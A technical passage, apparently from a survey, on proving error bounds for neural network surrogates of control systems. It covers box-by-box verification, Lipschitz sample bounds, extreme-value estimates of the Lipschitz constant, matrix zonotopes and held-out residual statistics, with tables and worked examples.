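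The proof took most of the time on the harder systems, 194 of the 215 seconds for the jet engine and 278 of the 308 for the exponential system, although these networks had only 26 and 28 hidden neurons. A method this slow on such small networks will not scale to the larger ones that people train for robots or aircraft.

### What a tighter bound costs

A smaller ε gives a narrower tube, but the network that achieves it may be harder to analyse. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) measured this trade-off in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* using three kinds of network, each of which needs a different reachability tool. Step functions in the last hidden layer give dynamics that are constant on each piece, ReLU units give affine pieces, and sigmoid units give a single smooth nonlinear system. The table shows averages over repeated runs. The error bound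 is summed over the coordinates, and the tube covers a horizon of one second.

| System | Network | Error bound | Total time (s) | Tube computation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank, 1 variable | Constant pieces | 0.22 | 7.3 | 0.01 |
| | Affine pieces | 0.09 | 70.4 | 0.08 |
| | Sigmoid | 0.07 | 18.3 | 4.4 |
| Non-Lipschitz system, 2 variables | Constant pieces | 1.97 | 33.0 | 16.0 |
| | Affine pieces | 0.12 | 86.5 | 4.4 |
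| | Sigmoid | 0.08 | 368 | 266 |
| Water tank, 4 variables | Constant pieces | 2.57 | 232 | 15.8 |
| | Affine pieces | 0.80 | 21.5 | 0.13 |
| | Sigmoid | 0.35 | 133 | 29.9 |

Sigmoid networks had the smallest error but made the reachable tube slow to compute. Constant pieces were quick for one variable but lost that advantage in higher dimensions, partly because a large ε makes the sets spread over many pieces. Step functions also have zero gradient almost everywhere, so Edwards and colleagues had to train those networks with a particle swarm, a search method that scales poorly. Affine pieces look like the best default based on these figures.

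The trade-off worsens as the dimension grows. On a water tank system with six variables, the affine abstraction took 426 seconds on average, 323 of them for the proof, and one run spent 1,619 seconds on the proof. The bound was 1.30 summed over the six coordinates, or about 0.22 per coordinate if spread evenly, in a domain that is 1 wide. An error of that size per unit of time would soon fill much of the domain.

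### Proving the bound box by box

Both papers use an SMT solver to handle a network and a nonlinear function at once, which is slow. Mathiesen and colleagues instead replace the nonlinear function with linear lower and upper bounds on small boxes.

1. Cover D with boxes, each with a centre c and a half-width in every direction.
2. On each box, write f(x) as f(c) + J(c)(x − c) plus a remainder, where J is the Jacobian. Compute an interval for each coordinate of the remainder that holds everywhere in the box. If M bounds the norm of a coordinate's matrix of second derivatives, its remainder is at most ½M‖x − c‖². For convex or concave functions the remainder has only one sign, which gives a tighter interval.
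3. If the interval is wider than ε, split the box and start again with the halves.
4. Otherwise, put two queries to the network verifier Marabou for each output coordinate. One asks whether the upper linear bound on f exceeds the network's output by ε or more anywhere in the box. The other asks whether the network's output exceeds the lower linear bound by ε or more.
5. If neither query has a solution, the error bound holds for that coordinate throughout the box.
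6. If Marabou returns a point, evaluate f and the network there. An actual error above ε makes the point a real counterexample, and the box fails. If the actual error is within ε, the counterexample is spurious: it exists only because the linear bounds are loose. Split the box and try again.

Step 5 is a proof because f always lies between the two linear bounds. The queries contain only linear functions and a ReLU network, which network verifiers handle well.

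We can illustrate the steps by giving the scalar example a better surrogate, x + 0.1|x| + u. Two more ReLU units are enough to compute |x|. The surrogate closed-loop map becomes 0.9x + 0.1|x|, while the true map is still 0.9x + 0.1x². Suppose we want to prove ε = 0.03 on [−1, 1]. With a single box centred at 0, the linear part is 0.9x and the remainder interval is [0, 0.1]. This interval is wider than 0.03, so the method splits the box. If the method had queried Marabou without splitting, Marabou might have returned x = 0 as a counterexample, because the upper bound there exceeds the network's output by 0.1. That counterexample would have been spurious, since both maps are zero at x = 0.

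On the half [0, 1], the centre is 0.5, the linear part is x − 0.025, and the remainder interval is [0, 0.025]. The surrogate equals x on this half, so the true map minus the surrogate lies between −0.025 and 0, and neither query has a solution. The same calculation works on [−1, 0], so two boxes are enough to prove the bound. A claim of ε = 0.02 would fail with a real counterexample such as x = 0.5, where the plant goes to 0.475 and the surrogate predicts 0.5.

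With the new surrogate and ε = 0.03, the tube from [0.4, 0.6] is [0.1, 0.9] after ten steps, compared with [−0.512, 0.861] for the original surrogate and ε = 0.1. But the new surrogate has Lipschitz constant 1, so its tube keeps widening and leaves the domain at step 14, whereas the original surrogate's tube never does. The two-sided check bounds the positive and negative errors separately, so we can use the error set [−0.025, 0] instead of a symmetric one. The tube after ten steps is then [0.15, 0.6], and it stays inside [−1, 1] for any number of steps.

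The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of boxes. Halving a box in every direction cuts the remainder to about a quarter but produces 2ⁿ boxes in n dimensions, or 128 in seven. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore split one side at a time, choosing the variable that contributes most to the Taylor error and starting with variables that enter the equation nonlinearly. They also treat each output coordinate separately. In the jet engine model, for example, one of the two equations is linear, so its Taylor model is exact on a box of any size. The boxes are independent, so several processors can share the work. The method can also use a different ε on each box.

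They compared the method with dReal on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Some of the times were:

| System | Variables | Box method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.56 s | 458.91 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.35 s | 234.52 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 19.27 s | More than 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 69.47 s | More than 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 94.51 s | More than 1 hour |

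The box method certified the full domain for all ten systems with networks of this size, while dReal finished within the hour on only the two one-variable systems shown above. The box method proved the water tank bound about 820 times faster than dReal. For a water tank network with 12 neurons, both methods took 0.02 seconds, so the speedup comes from the larger networks. The spacecraft's seven variables are five states and two control inputs. Its time of 94.5 seconds is hard to interpret because the benchmark appendix gives neither ε nor a domain for it, and a loose bound on a small domain is much easier to prove than a tight bound on a large one.

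For the water tank, the larger network's error in the rate of change is at most ε = 0.007 on [0.1, 10]. The slope of 1.5 − √x is at most −0.158 on that domain, so the plant's trajectories converge at a rate of at least 0.158. By the logarithmic-norm bound of the previous section, the accumulated error in the tube never exceeds 0.007/0.158, or about 0.044. For the smaller network, with ε = 0.097, the same calculation gives 0.61. Certifying the larger network took only about half a second longer.

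Bound propagation is another way to prove the error bound. The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how the verifier α,β-CROWN computes certified bounds over a box for functions that combine ordinary nonlinear terms with neural networks. The difference f − f̂ is such a function, so an analyst could bound it directly and split the box wherever the bound is too loose.

### A larger network as the reference

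The reference model can itself be a network, for instance when an engineer compresses a large learned model to fit on a small computer. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They then trained a network with five layers of 128 neurons to copy it, which cut the parameters from about 4.2 million to 67,000. The Taylor remainder does not apply to a ReLU network, which has no second derivatives at its kinks, so they used CROWN to compute linear bounds on the large network instead.

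The proof succeeded with ε = 0.6, which is 1% of the domain's width of 60 units in each direction. It took 89 hours and 13 minutes and went through 3,504,327 boxes. The training data had a time step of 0.02, so if the network is applied once per step, fifty steps cover one unit of time. Over those steps, the error bound would grow to 50 × 0.6 = 30, half the width of the domain, even if the system did not magnify errors, and the Lorenz system does. The experiment shows that the method can handle a network with millions of parameters, but this bound would be useful only for a very short tube.

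One difficulty is that bounding two similar networks separately ignores their similarity. For example, if a network computes 0.9x on [−1, 1] and its compressed version computes 0.89x, their outputs lie in [−0.9, 0.9] and [−0.89, 0.89], so interval bounds alone allow a difference of 1.79. The actual difference is 0.01x, which is at most 0.01. Linear bounds in x, such as those from CROWN, keep some of this dependence. *SimCert* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, passing symbolic bounds through both networks together and tracking the difference layer by layer. This gives a much tighter bound on the difference when the two networks have similar weights.

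Replacing a network can also save time in the reachability analysis. Edwards and colleagues used a neural ODE, a network that gives the rate of change of the state, with three hidden layers of hyperbolic tangent units. Flow* needed 205 seconds to compute its reachable tube. With a piecewise affine abstraction, the process took about 18 seconds on average, including training and proof, but introduced an error with a bound of 0.20.

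### When only part of the domain passes

Another experiment by Mathiesen and colleagues shows that a low average error is weak evidence for a uniform bound. Their network predicts a whole trajectory at once. It encodes a two-variable starting state in a space where the dynamics are approximately linear, multiplies repeatedly by a matrix, and decodes the results into the starting state and the next 50 states. The reference is a quadratic system with an exact solution, sampled every 0.02 time units, and the domain is the square [−0.5, 0.5]².

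The mean squared error on validation data was 0.002. An error of 0.1 has a square of 0.01, so up to 20% of predictions could still miss a tolerance of ε = 0.1. The method certified that 99.03% of the domain meets this tolerance and found 29 counterexamples, in 163 seconds. Any violations must lie in the remaining 0.97% of the domain, and the method identifies where that region is.

The 29 counterexamples come from only two starting states, both near a corner of the square, where training data is often sparse. Each counterexample pairs a starting state with one output coordinate, and a badly predicted trajectory violates the tolerance in many coordinates at once. The remaining 0.97% of the domain may also include many states that the network predicts well, because the method stops splitting a box once it finds a real counterexample, even if most of the box is within tolerance.

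Partial certification establishes the error bound on the union of the certified boxes, so the analyst can still use the bound there. dReal returns only a single counterexample, with no information about the rest of the domain. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest keeping the system out of the uncertified regions. An engineer could also collect more training data near the failed boxes and repeat the proof.

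The gaps are more restrictive for a one-step surrogate than for a trajectory predictor. With a trajectory predictor, only the starting set has to avoid them. The bound already covers the accumulated error at each of the 50 steps, so the tube is the set of predicted states enlarged by 0.1, with no recursion. With a one-step surrogate, the whole tube has to stay within certified boxes. In the scalar example, suppose the proof covered 99% of the domain [−1, 1], missing only the interval from 0.50 to 0.52. The starting set [0.4, 0.6] contains that gap, so the recursion could not take a single step from the full starting set. The certified percentage measures volume, not the probability that a run will be covered.

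### Differential equations and solvers as references

The box method needs a formula for whatever the network predicts. The differential equation is that formula when the network predicts a rate of change, but for a network that predicts the state at a later time, the formula would be the equation's solution, which usually has no closed form. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) are of this second kind, since they take a time as input and return a state. Their training penalises the defect, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the differential equation. Papers on PINNs usually call the defect the residual, although it is not a difference between two states.

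A small defect at the training points does not guarantee a small error in the state. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) construct functions that match the solution exactly at n evenly spaced points but differ from it by 1 almost everywhere between them. The training error is zero for every n, but the functions never approach the solution. The analyst therefore needs a bound on the defect at every time. If the defect never exceeds η, the logarithmic-norm formula from the previous section, with η in place of ε, bounds the error in the state.

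*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) derives both lower bounds and upper bounds of this type without using the exact solution. A lower bound above the tolerance proves that the network's error exceeds the tolerance. A large upper bound does not prove this, because it may be loose.

Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) point out in *Learn and Verify* that implementations of such formulas often fall short of proof because they estimate the constants from finitely many points and ignore rounding errors. Their method avoids the constants. For an equation u′ = f(t, u) with one variable, they train a lower curve that rises no faster than the equation prescribes and an upper curve that rises no slower. If the lower curve starts at or below the initial value and the upper curve starts at or above it, the true solution stays between them. A computer checks both slope conditions with interval arithmetic,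 which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and it subdivides the time interval wherever the check is inconclusive. The two curves enclose the solution from every initial value between their starting points, so for one variable the method yields a tube.

A certificate can also cover a single prediction. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) uses a small independent program to compute guaranteed error bounds for each output, whichever solver or network produced it. For networks designed to output physically admissible fields, the bounds were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and 0.3% to 25% wide outside it. This method suits a designer who needs one trustworthy number, but a reachable tube requires a bound that holds for infinitely many states at once.

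With a large simulator as the reference, even a single guaranteed bound may be out of reach, and engineers search for the worst error instead. Ellinas and colleagues did this for PINNs that replace generator models with two, four and six states inside a power-grid simulator. They first turn the error-growth bound described in the previous section into an accuracy requirement for the surrogate. If Δ is the largest deviation that the simulation may show, it is enough that the error in the generator's output stays below

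Δ / [(1 + K₁)·L·K₂·Φ + K₂].

Here K₁ and K₂ measure how strongly the grid's voltages react to the generator's state and to its output, and L measures how strongly those voltages affect the generator's dynamics. Φ is the multiplier (e^{αT} − 1)/α for a horizon T and growth rate α. With K₁ = K₂ = L = 1 and α = 0, the surrogate's error may be at most a third of Δ for a one-second horizon and a seventeenth of Δ for an eight-second horizon.

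They then searched for the starting conditions and disturbances that maximise the difference between the surrogate and the reference solver. Some searches followed gradients through the solver, and another treated it as a black box. Each used at most 100 simulated trajectories per model. These searches found larger errors than random sampling did, and the largest were near the edges of the operating region. The defect was also a poor guide to the error in the state, which is the error that matters, because the defect appeared in short bursts around fast transients while the state error built up over time.

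Ellinas and colleagues call this procedure verification, but they state that the results are "not formal global certificates". The search gives a lower bound on the worst error, and the tube needs an upper bound. A surrogate fails the acceptance test if the search finds an error above the allowed threshold, but one that passes may still have a larger error that the 100 trajectories did not reveal. Ellinas and colleagues conclude that the surrogates are promising for restricted operating regions but not yet as unrestricted replacements, which seems right given how the errors grew towards the edges.

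### From the reference model to the machine

Even a complete proof bounds the surrogate's error only relative to the reference model. The spacecraft equations, for example, describe a planar orbit around a point mass and leave out atmospheric drag and the flattening of the Earth, so the certificate does not cover the effect of either on a real spacecraft. In the Lorenz experiment, the reference is a trained network, and the proof would hold even if that network had learned the Lorenz system badly.

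Suppose the machine in the scalar example follows x + 0.15x² + u, while the engineer's reference model has 0.1 as the coefficient of x². The proof that the improved surrogate is within 0.03 of the reference on [−1, 1] is still correct. But at x = 1, the machine moves to 1.05 while the surrogate predicts 1.00, an error of 0.05, so a tube with error radius 0.03 might not contain the machine's state.

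If the reference model differs from the machine by at most γ throughout D, the triangle inequality gives a total error of at most ε + γ. Here γ = 0.05, so a radius of 0.08 is safe. The disturbance δ in the definition of a neural abstraction can account for the difference between the reference and the machine, since it allows the plant to depart from its equations by a stated amount. Finding γ requires measurements of the machine and some assumption about how it behaves between those measurements, because comparing the surrogate with the reference cannot supply this bound.

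## Bounding the error between samples with a Lipschitz constant

An engineer without a trustworthy reference model can still measure the residual at finitely many states and inputs. Those measurements, combined with a Lipschitz constant of the residual, bound its size between the samples.

Let r(z) = f(z) − f̂(z) be the residual at a state and input z = (x, u), and let L be a Lipschitz constant of r on the domain D. Let e be the largest size of r among the samples in D, and let b be the dispersion, the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest sample. For any z in D with nearest sample z̄,

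‖r(z)‖ ≤ ‖r(z) − r(z̄)‖ + ‖r(z̄)‖ ≤ L·b + e.

The error radius ε = L·b + e is therefore valid everywhere in D. Knuth and colleagues illustrate the bound with a plant that has one state and no input, and a linear surrogate on the interval [−1, 2]. There L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, and they report ε = 0.1859. More than a third of this radius comes from L·b, the term for the gaps between samples.

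In the running example, the residual is 0.1x², and its steepest slope on [−1, 1] is 0.2. Suppose the engineer measures the residual at 21 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1. Neighbouring points are 0.1 apart, so b = 0.05. The largest measured residual is 0.1, at the two ends, so the radius is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11, slightly more than the true maximum of 0.1.

With that small excess, the upper end of the tube moves from y to 0.9y + 0.11, so it approaches 1.1 instead of 1. Starting from 0.6, it reaches 0.997 at step 15 and 1.007 at step 16, which is outside the domain, so the recursion and its guarantee have to stop there. With 201 samples the radius falls to 0.101, but the tube still leaves the domain, at step 36.

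The engineer can also get a tighter bound from the same 21 samples. Each sample x̄ bounds the size of the residual at x by |r(x̄)| + L|x − x̄|, so the smallest of these bounds is also valid. Between two neighbouring samples a distance h apart, with residuals of size r₁ and r₂, the smallest bound is at most (r₁ + r₂)/2 + L·h/2. In the example, this value is largest between 0.9 and 1, where it is (0.081 + 0.1)/2 + 0.01 = 0.1005. With that radius, the tube stays in the domain until step 42.

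The kind of guarantee depends on how the engineer collects the samples. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes grids from random samples. On a grid the dispersion is known, so the guarantee is deterministic if L is large enough. Random samples may leave a large region unsampled, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

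Recorded trajectories rarely form a grid, and their dispersion is hard to compute. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch et al., 2021) suggests approximating it by the largest distance from any sample to its nearest other sample, assuming the data are evenly spread. If they are not, this estimate can be far too small. For example, if all the samples on [−1, 1] lie in [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1], with several in each interval, the estimate is at most 0.1, but the point 0 is at least 0.9 from every sample.

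### Where the constant comes from

Physical knowledge can limit the slope of the plant. For example, if a spring of stiffness at most k pulls on a mass m, the acceleration changes by at most k/m per metre. But the error bound requires a limit on the slope of the residual, which also depends on the surrogate. By the triangle inequality, the sum of the plant's and surrogate's Lipschitz constants is a valid constant for the residual, but it can be very loose. In the running example it is 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0, ten times the true value. With 21 samples the radius then becomes 0.2, and the tube leaves the domain at step 4.

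Knowing the range of the slope is much more useful than knowing its maximum absolute value. Suppose the engineer knows that the slope of the true closed-loop map lies between 0.7 and 1.1 on [−1, 1]. The surrogate's slope is 0.9, so the slope of the residual lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and L = 0.2. With several variables, the same subtraction works for each partial derivative.

A certified Lipschitz constant for the network covers only the surrogate's contribution to the error, and Knuth and colleagues note that the methods that scale to larger networks give looser bounds. The plant's Lipschitz constant still has to come from physics or data. For example, *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), which certifies the stability of large networks of subsystems, needs four Lipschitz constants. Three follow from formulas, and the fourth, which belongs to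 the unknown dynamics, is estimated from data. The paper argues that relying on one estimated constant is not overly restrictive, but the certificate still fails if that estimate is too small.

Data alone cannot prove that an estimate of L is large enough. The slope between two noise-free samples cannot exceed L, so the largest sampled slope approaches L from below. In the running example, the residual could have a spike of height 0.1 at x = 0.95 that falls to zero before reaching the samples at 0.9 and 1. All 21 measurements would be the same, but the residual at 0.95 would be 0.19, well above the radius of 0.11. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) calls a guaranteed upper bound on smoothness intractable without further regularity assumptions, then approximates the constant from data because nothing better is available. Keslin (2026) similarly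 concludes in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that, unless someone has sampled every point, data can give a lower confidence bound on the constant but not an upper one.

### Estimating the constant from extreme slopes

Knuth and colleagues try to get past the largest sampled slope with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They estimate L in five steps:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of points from the domain. For each pair, divide the distance between the two residuals by the distance between the two points. Keep the largest of these slopes.
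2. Repeat this for many batches to get a sample of maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w below γ, and 1 from γ upwards. The parameter γ is the largest value that the maxima can take, so its fitted value γ̂ is an estimate of L.
4. Compare the fitted curve with the observed maxima using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Reject the fit if the p-value is below 0.05.
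5. Add a margin to γ̂. The margin is the standard error of the fit times a normal quantile, which is 1.96 for a probability ρ of 0.975.

Step 3 relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of the rescaled maximum of independent draws approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. Of these, only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit.

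In the running example, the slope of the residual between two points x and y is 0.1|x + y|, which is close to 0.2 only when both points are near the same end of [−1, 1]. For uniformly drawn points, a slope exceeds 0.2 − t with probability 25t² when t is small. The largest of N slopes is therefore below 0.2 − t with probability about exp(−25Nt²). This is a reverse Weibull distribution with γ = 0.2 and β = 2. With 100 pairs in each batch, the maxima average about 0.182, so the fit has to extrapolate from there to 0.2.

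Knuth and colleagues obtained these estimates for the residual:

| System | Samples used for L | Fitted γ̂ | Margin | Estimate of L | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.118 | 0.56 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.216 | 0.43 |
| Robot arm | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.58 |
| Robot arm near a table | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.37 |

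The controller's two other constants are estimated in the same way. The combined probability of about 0.93 is ρ³, which assumes that the three estimates use independent samples. Without independence, the three failure probabilities add up to at most 0.075, so the combined probability is still at least 0.925.

These probabilities depend on assumptions that the data do not establish. Knuth and colleagues point out that ρ is valid only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. For the robot arm, 275 samples form at most 137 pairs that share no points. Splitting these into batches leaves either few pairs in each batch or few batches to fit. Reusing points gives more pairs, but the pairs are then no longer independent.

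The goodness-of-fit test does not show that the fitted curve is correct. A p-value of 0.43 means that a mismatch at least this large would be common if the curve were correct, not that the curve has a 43% chance of being correct. The standard test also assumes that the analyst chose the curve before seeing the data, but here the fit and the test use the same maxima, which makes the test too lenient.

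A test on sampled slopes also cannot detect a steep region that the samples miss. Suppose the spike at x = 0.95 is 0.0002 wide, one ten-thousandth of the domain, and has a slope of about 1,000. If the engineer draws 1,000 pairs, there is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 points falls on the spike. The estimate would then be near 0.2, and the fit would probably pass the test. Mechanical contact or a valve that opens suddenly can produce narrow regions like this. The extreme-value estimate is more careful than taking the largest sampled slope, but it cannot support a sound guarantee. The figure of 0.93 is best treated as conditional on the statistical model being correct.

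### How the number of samples grows with dimension

The gap term L·b becomes hard to keep small as the number of variables grows. Keeping 21 points on each axis of [−1, 1] takes 441 samples in two dimensions, about 86 million in six and about 7 × 10¹⁵ in twelve. Even with this spacing, the dispersion increases from 0.05 in one dimension to 0.17 in twelve, because the centre of a grid cell gets farther from its corners. Samari and colleagues conclude that such methods mainly suit simulators, which can start from any state as often as needed.

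Knuth and colleagues trained the quadrotor model, which has twelve state and input dimensions, on nine million samples spread evenly over a box near hover by a quasi-random sequence. The twelfth root of nine million is about 3.8, so this amounts to fewer than four points per axis. A regular grid with four points per axis would have 16.8 million points and a dispersion of about 0.75 on that box. With L = 0.216, the gap term alone would be about 0.16, more than the entire ε of 0.134 that they report. Halving the dispersion would take 4,096 times as many samples.

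They avoid covering the box by defining the trusted domain as a union of balls of radius r around training points. No point of the domain is then farther than r from a sample, so the dispersion is at most r by construction. The planner also needs room for the model error, and this is easy to check if r is greater than ε. A planned state and input within r − ε of one training point then has its whole ε-ball inside the domain. Since ε is at most L·r + e, it is enough that L < 1 and

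r > e/(1 − L).

To keep e small, the algorithm first discards training points whose error is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. Knuth and colleagues tuned that number by hand to values between 3 and 8. The algorithm then starts with a small r, estimates L on the resulting balls and computes ε. If r does not exceed ε, it raises r to just above ε and repeats the estimate. It stops without a valid r if L reaches 1.

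The balls can occupy very little of the space. With a radius of 0.15, nine million balls in twelve dimensions would fill at most about 0.01% of the volume of the quadrotor's box. With a radius of 0.3, they would fill at most about 40%, but the gap term could be twice as large. A planner can choose a path that stays near the data, as theirs does, but a given controller determines its reachable tube, so all of the tube's sets have to fit inside the balls.

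Fixing the controller also helps because the tube then depends on the residual only at pairs (x, π(x)), so the engineer has to cover six state dimensions instead of twelve. Nine million samples would give about 14 points per axis. The samples must come from that controller, and L must bound the slope of the closed-loop residual, which includes the effect of the controller's slope.

L also becomes harder to estimate as the dimension grows. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses a worst case in which a function reaches its steepest slope at only one point. With n random samples in d dimensions, the probability that the largest sampled slope falls short of L by more than a tolerance δ is at most 3·exp(−κnδ^(2d−1)), where κ depends on d. Halving the tolerance without weakening this bound takes 8 times as many samples in two dimensions and about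 8.4 million times as many in twelve. L may be much easier to estimate for a typical residual, but the engineer cannot tell from the samples whether it is.

### Why noise breaks slope estimates

Knuth and colleagues assume that the plant is deterministic. If the same state and input can lead to different next states, two samples may have zero distance between their inputs but a positive distance between their outputs, and estimating the slope then requires dividing by zero.

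Noise can inflate the estimated Lipschitz constant even when no two inputs coincide. Suppose each measured next state in the running example has noise of up to 0.001. Two samples 0.001 apart can then differ by 0.002 from noise alone, which looks like a slope of 2, ten times the true constant. More data make the problem worse because the closest pairs get closer together. The engineer can use only pairs at least 0.1 apart, which limits the effect of noise on the slope to 0.02, but these pairs can miss a short steep stretch.

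Keslin handles noise with a hypothesis test. The method measures the output several times at each sampled point and assumes that the noise is normal. For each candidate constant λ, it finds the function with Lipschitz constant at most λ that best fits the measured averages, and rejects λ if the fit is too poor. The smallest λ that the test does not reject is a lower confidence bound on the true constant. Keslin proves that the test eventually rejects every λ below the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. Lowering the confidence level makes the bound more likely to exceed the true constant, but the proof does not give a number of samples at which it reliably does so.

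Noise also increases the error radius. If the noise never exceeds w̄, the true residual at a sample can be larger than the measured one by up to w̄, and new noise can add up to another w̄ when the system runs. If e is the largest measured residual, the radius becomes L·b + e + 2w̄.

### Keeping every model that fits the data

The methods so far choose one surrogate and bound its error. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*, instead compute a tube from all the models that the data allow. For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, they assume that the noise w lies in a known zonotope. Let X and U hold the recorded states and inputs, one column per sample, and let X₊ hold the next states. Then X₊ = AX + BU + W for some unknown noise matrix W, so

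[A B] = (X₊ − W)·P,

where P is a right inverse of X stacked on U. Such an inverse exists if the data excite every direction of the state and input space. Letting W range over all the noise that the bound permits gives a matrix zonotope, a zonotope whose centre and generators are matrices. It contains the true model. To get the next set of the tube, the method applies the whole matrix zonotope to the current set and the inputs, and then adds the noise zonotope.

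The tube is sound if the noise bound is correct, but it can be extremely wide. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, compared it with a tube whose error term they calibrated on held-out trajectories. The plant was linear with five states, and the horizon was five steps. Both methods used the same 200 trajectories, and the matrix-zonotope method also received the true noise bound. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 data sets with two noise shapes:

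| Noise | Average volume ratio, matrix zonotope to calibrated | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same random value in all five states, up to 0.005 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Independent values in each state, up to 0.0173 | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁷ |

The volume ratio of 4.7 × 10⁷ exaggerates the difference because the sets are five-dimensional. Its fifth root is about 34, so the sets were about 34 times as wide in a typical direction, which still makes them useless for most safety checks. The two tubes also provide different guarantees. The matrix-zonotope tube covers every noise sequence within the bound, while the calibrated tube has to cover only 95% of trajectories, with 95% confidence in the calibration.

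The matrix-zonotope sets grow mainly because the model uncertainty multiplies the current set. A larger set produces a larger error, which makes the next set larger still. With independent noise, the volume of the matrix-zonotope sets grew by a factor of 3.1 million between the first and fifth steps, compared with a factor of 2.2 for the calibrated sets.

Going from 30 to 200 trajectories reduced the final volume by 1.3% for the first noise shape and 16% for the second. A scalar plant x⁺ = ax + w with noise of at most w̄ shows why more data helped so little. The formula gives a range for a with half-width w̄·Σ|xᵢ|/Σxᵢ². If every sample has x = 0.5, the half-width is 2w̄ for any number of samples, because the formula lets the noise take its worst value in all of them at once and does not require a single value of a to explain them all. Alanwar and colleagues add this requirement with constrained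 matrix zonotopes, which give tighter sets. Using them raised the computing time on a five-state example from about 0.008 seconds to 12.5 seconds.

For nonlinear plants, Alanwar and colleagues fit a new linear model by least squares at every step. They compute a box that contains the model's errors at all the data points, allow for noise, and add a second box to cover the error between the points. This is the same L·b + e bound, with a linear model as the surrogate. In a simulated chemical reactor, the reachable sets from the purely linear method failed to contain the model-based ones, so the extra terms are necessary.

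The second box can be too small, so its size is worth checking before implementing the algorithm. The algorithm sets its half-width to L·b/2, but the inequality in the proof only justifies L·b. For example, if the function is |x| on [−1, 1], slightly rounded at 0 to make it smooth, with samples at −0.5 and 0.5, then L = 1 and b = 0.5. The linear fit is the constant 0.5, which has no error at either sample. At x = 0 the error is almost 0.5, but the algorithm allows for only 0.25. The proof also uses the Lipschitz constant of the plant and does not account for how the linear model changes between a point and its nearest sample. Setting the half-width to L·b, where L is instead a Lipschitz constant of the difference between the plant and the linear model, avoids both problems.

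Newer versions keep the same assumptions. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) updates the set of models while the system runs, but its theorem for nonlinear plants still requires Lipschitz dynamics and "sufficiently dense data". Naderi and colleagues get tighter sets over long horizons by fitting a linear model in a transformed state space, though their theorem also takes a Lipschitz constant as given.

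Some plants have no finite L. Huang and colleagues tested one with two states, in which each state's next value includes 0.2 times the square root of its current magnitude. The slope of the square root is infinite at zero, and the second state crossed zero within five steps in every trajectory. The Lipschitz-based method does not apply to this plant, however many samples the engineer collects.

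## Using the largest held-out residual

An engineer with neither a reference model nor a trustworthy Lipschitz constant can still test the surrogate on recorded transitions not used in training. The common practice is to take the largest residual, perhaps multiply it by a safety factor such as 1.5, and use the result as the disturbance bound in the tube recursion. Some engineers keep a separate bound for each state variable. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes earlier methods that enclose all of a model's prediction errors in a multi-dimensional interval. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) builds such an interval from a neural network's errors on validation data.

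This takes a few lines of code and supports a precise claim about the share of new draws whose residual exceeds the radius. The claim does not cover every state in the domain.

### What the maximum guarantees

Suppose the engineer fixes the surrogate, then draws N transitions independently from some distribution and sets ε to the largest residual among them. Let t be the residual size that a new draw exceeds with probability p. The largest residual is below t only if all N residuals are, which happens with probability at most (1 − p)^N. So with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − p)^N, no more than a fraction p of new draws from the same distribution will exceed ε. For N = 59 and p = 0.05, (1 − p)^N is about 0.0485, so there is at least a 95% chance of drawing a test set that gives an ε exceeded by no more than 5% of new draws.

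| Share p of new draws above ε | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 405 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,062 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20,713 |

Going from 95% confidence to near certainty takes about seven times as many draws. Reducing p increases the number of draws faster, because that number is proportional to 1/p.

If the engineer in the running example draws 59 states uniformly from [−1, 1], the largest residual among them averages 0.097, slightly below the true maximum of 0.1. The states with residuals larger than the sampled maximum lie close to the ends of the domain.

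The argument fails if the test data influenced the surrogate. If the engineer trains 20 networks and keeps the one with the smallest maximum residual on the same 59 draws, the chance that at least one of the 20 maxima is too small can be as high as 20 × 0.0485 = 0.97. The guaranteed confidence then falls to 3%. The engineer can restore 95% confidence by comparing the networks on 117 draws instead, or by testing the chosen network on 59 new draws.

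### The spike that the test misses

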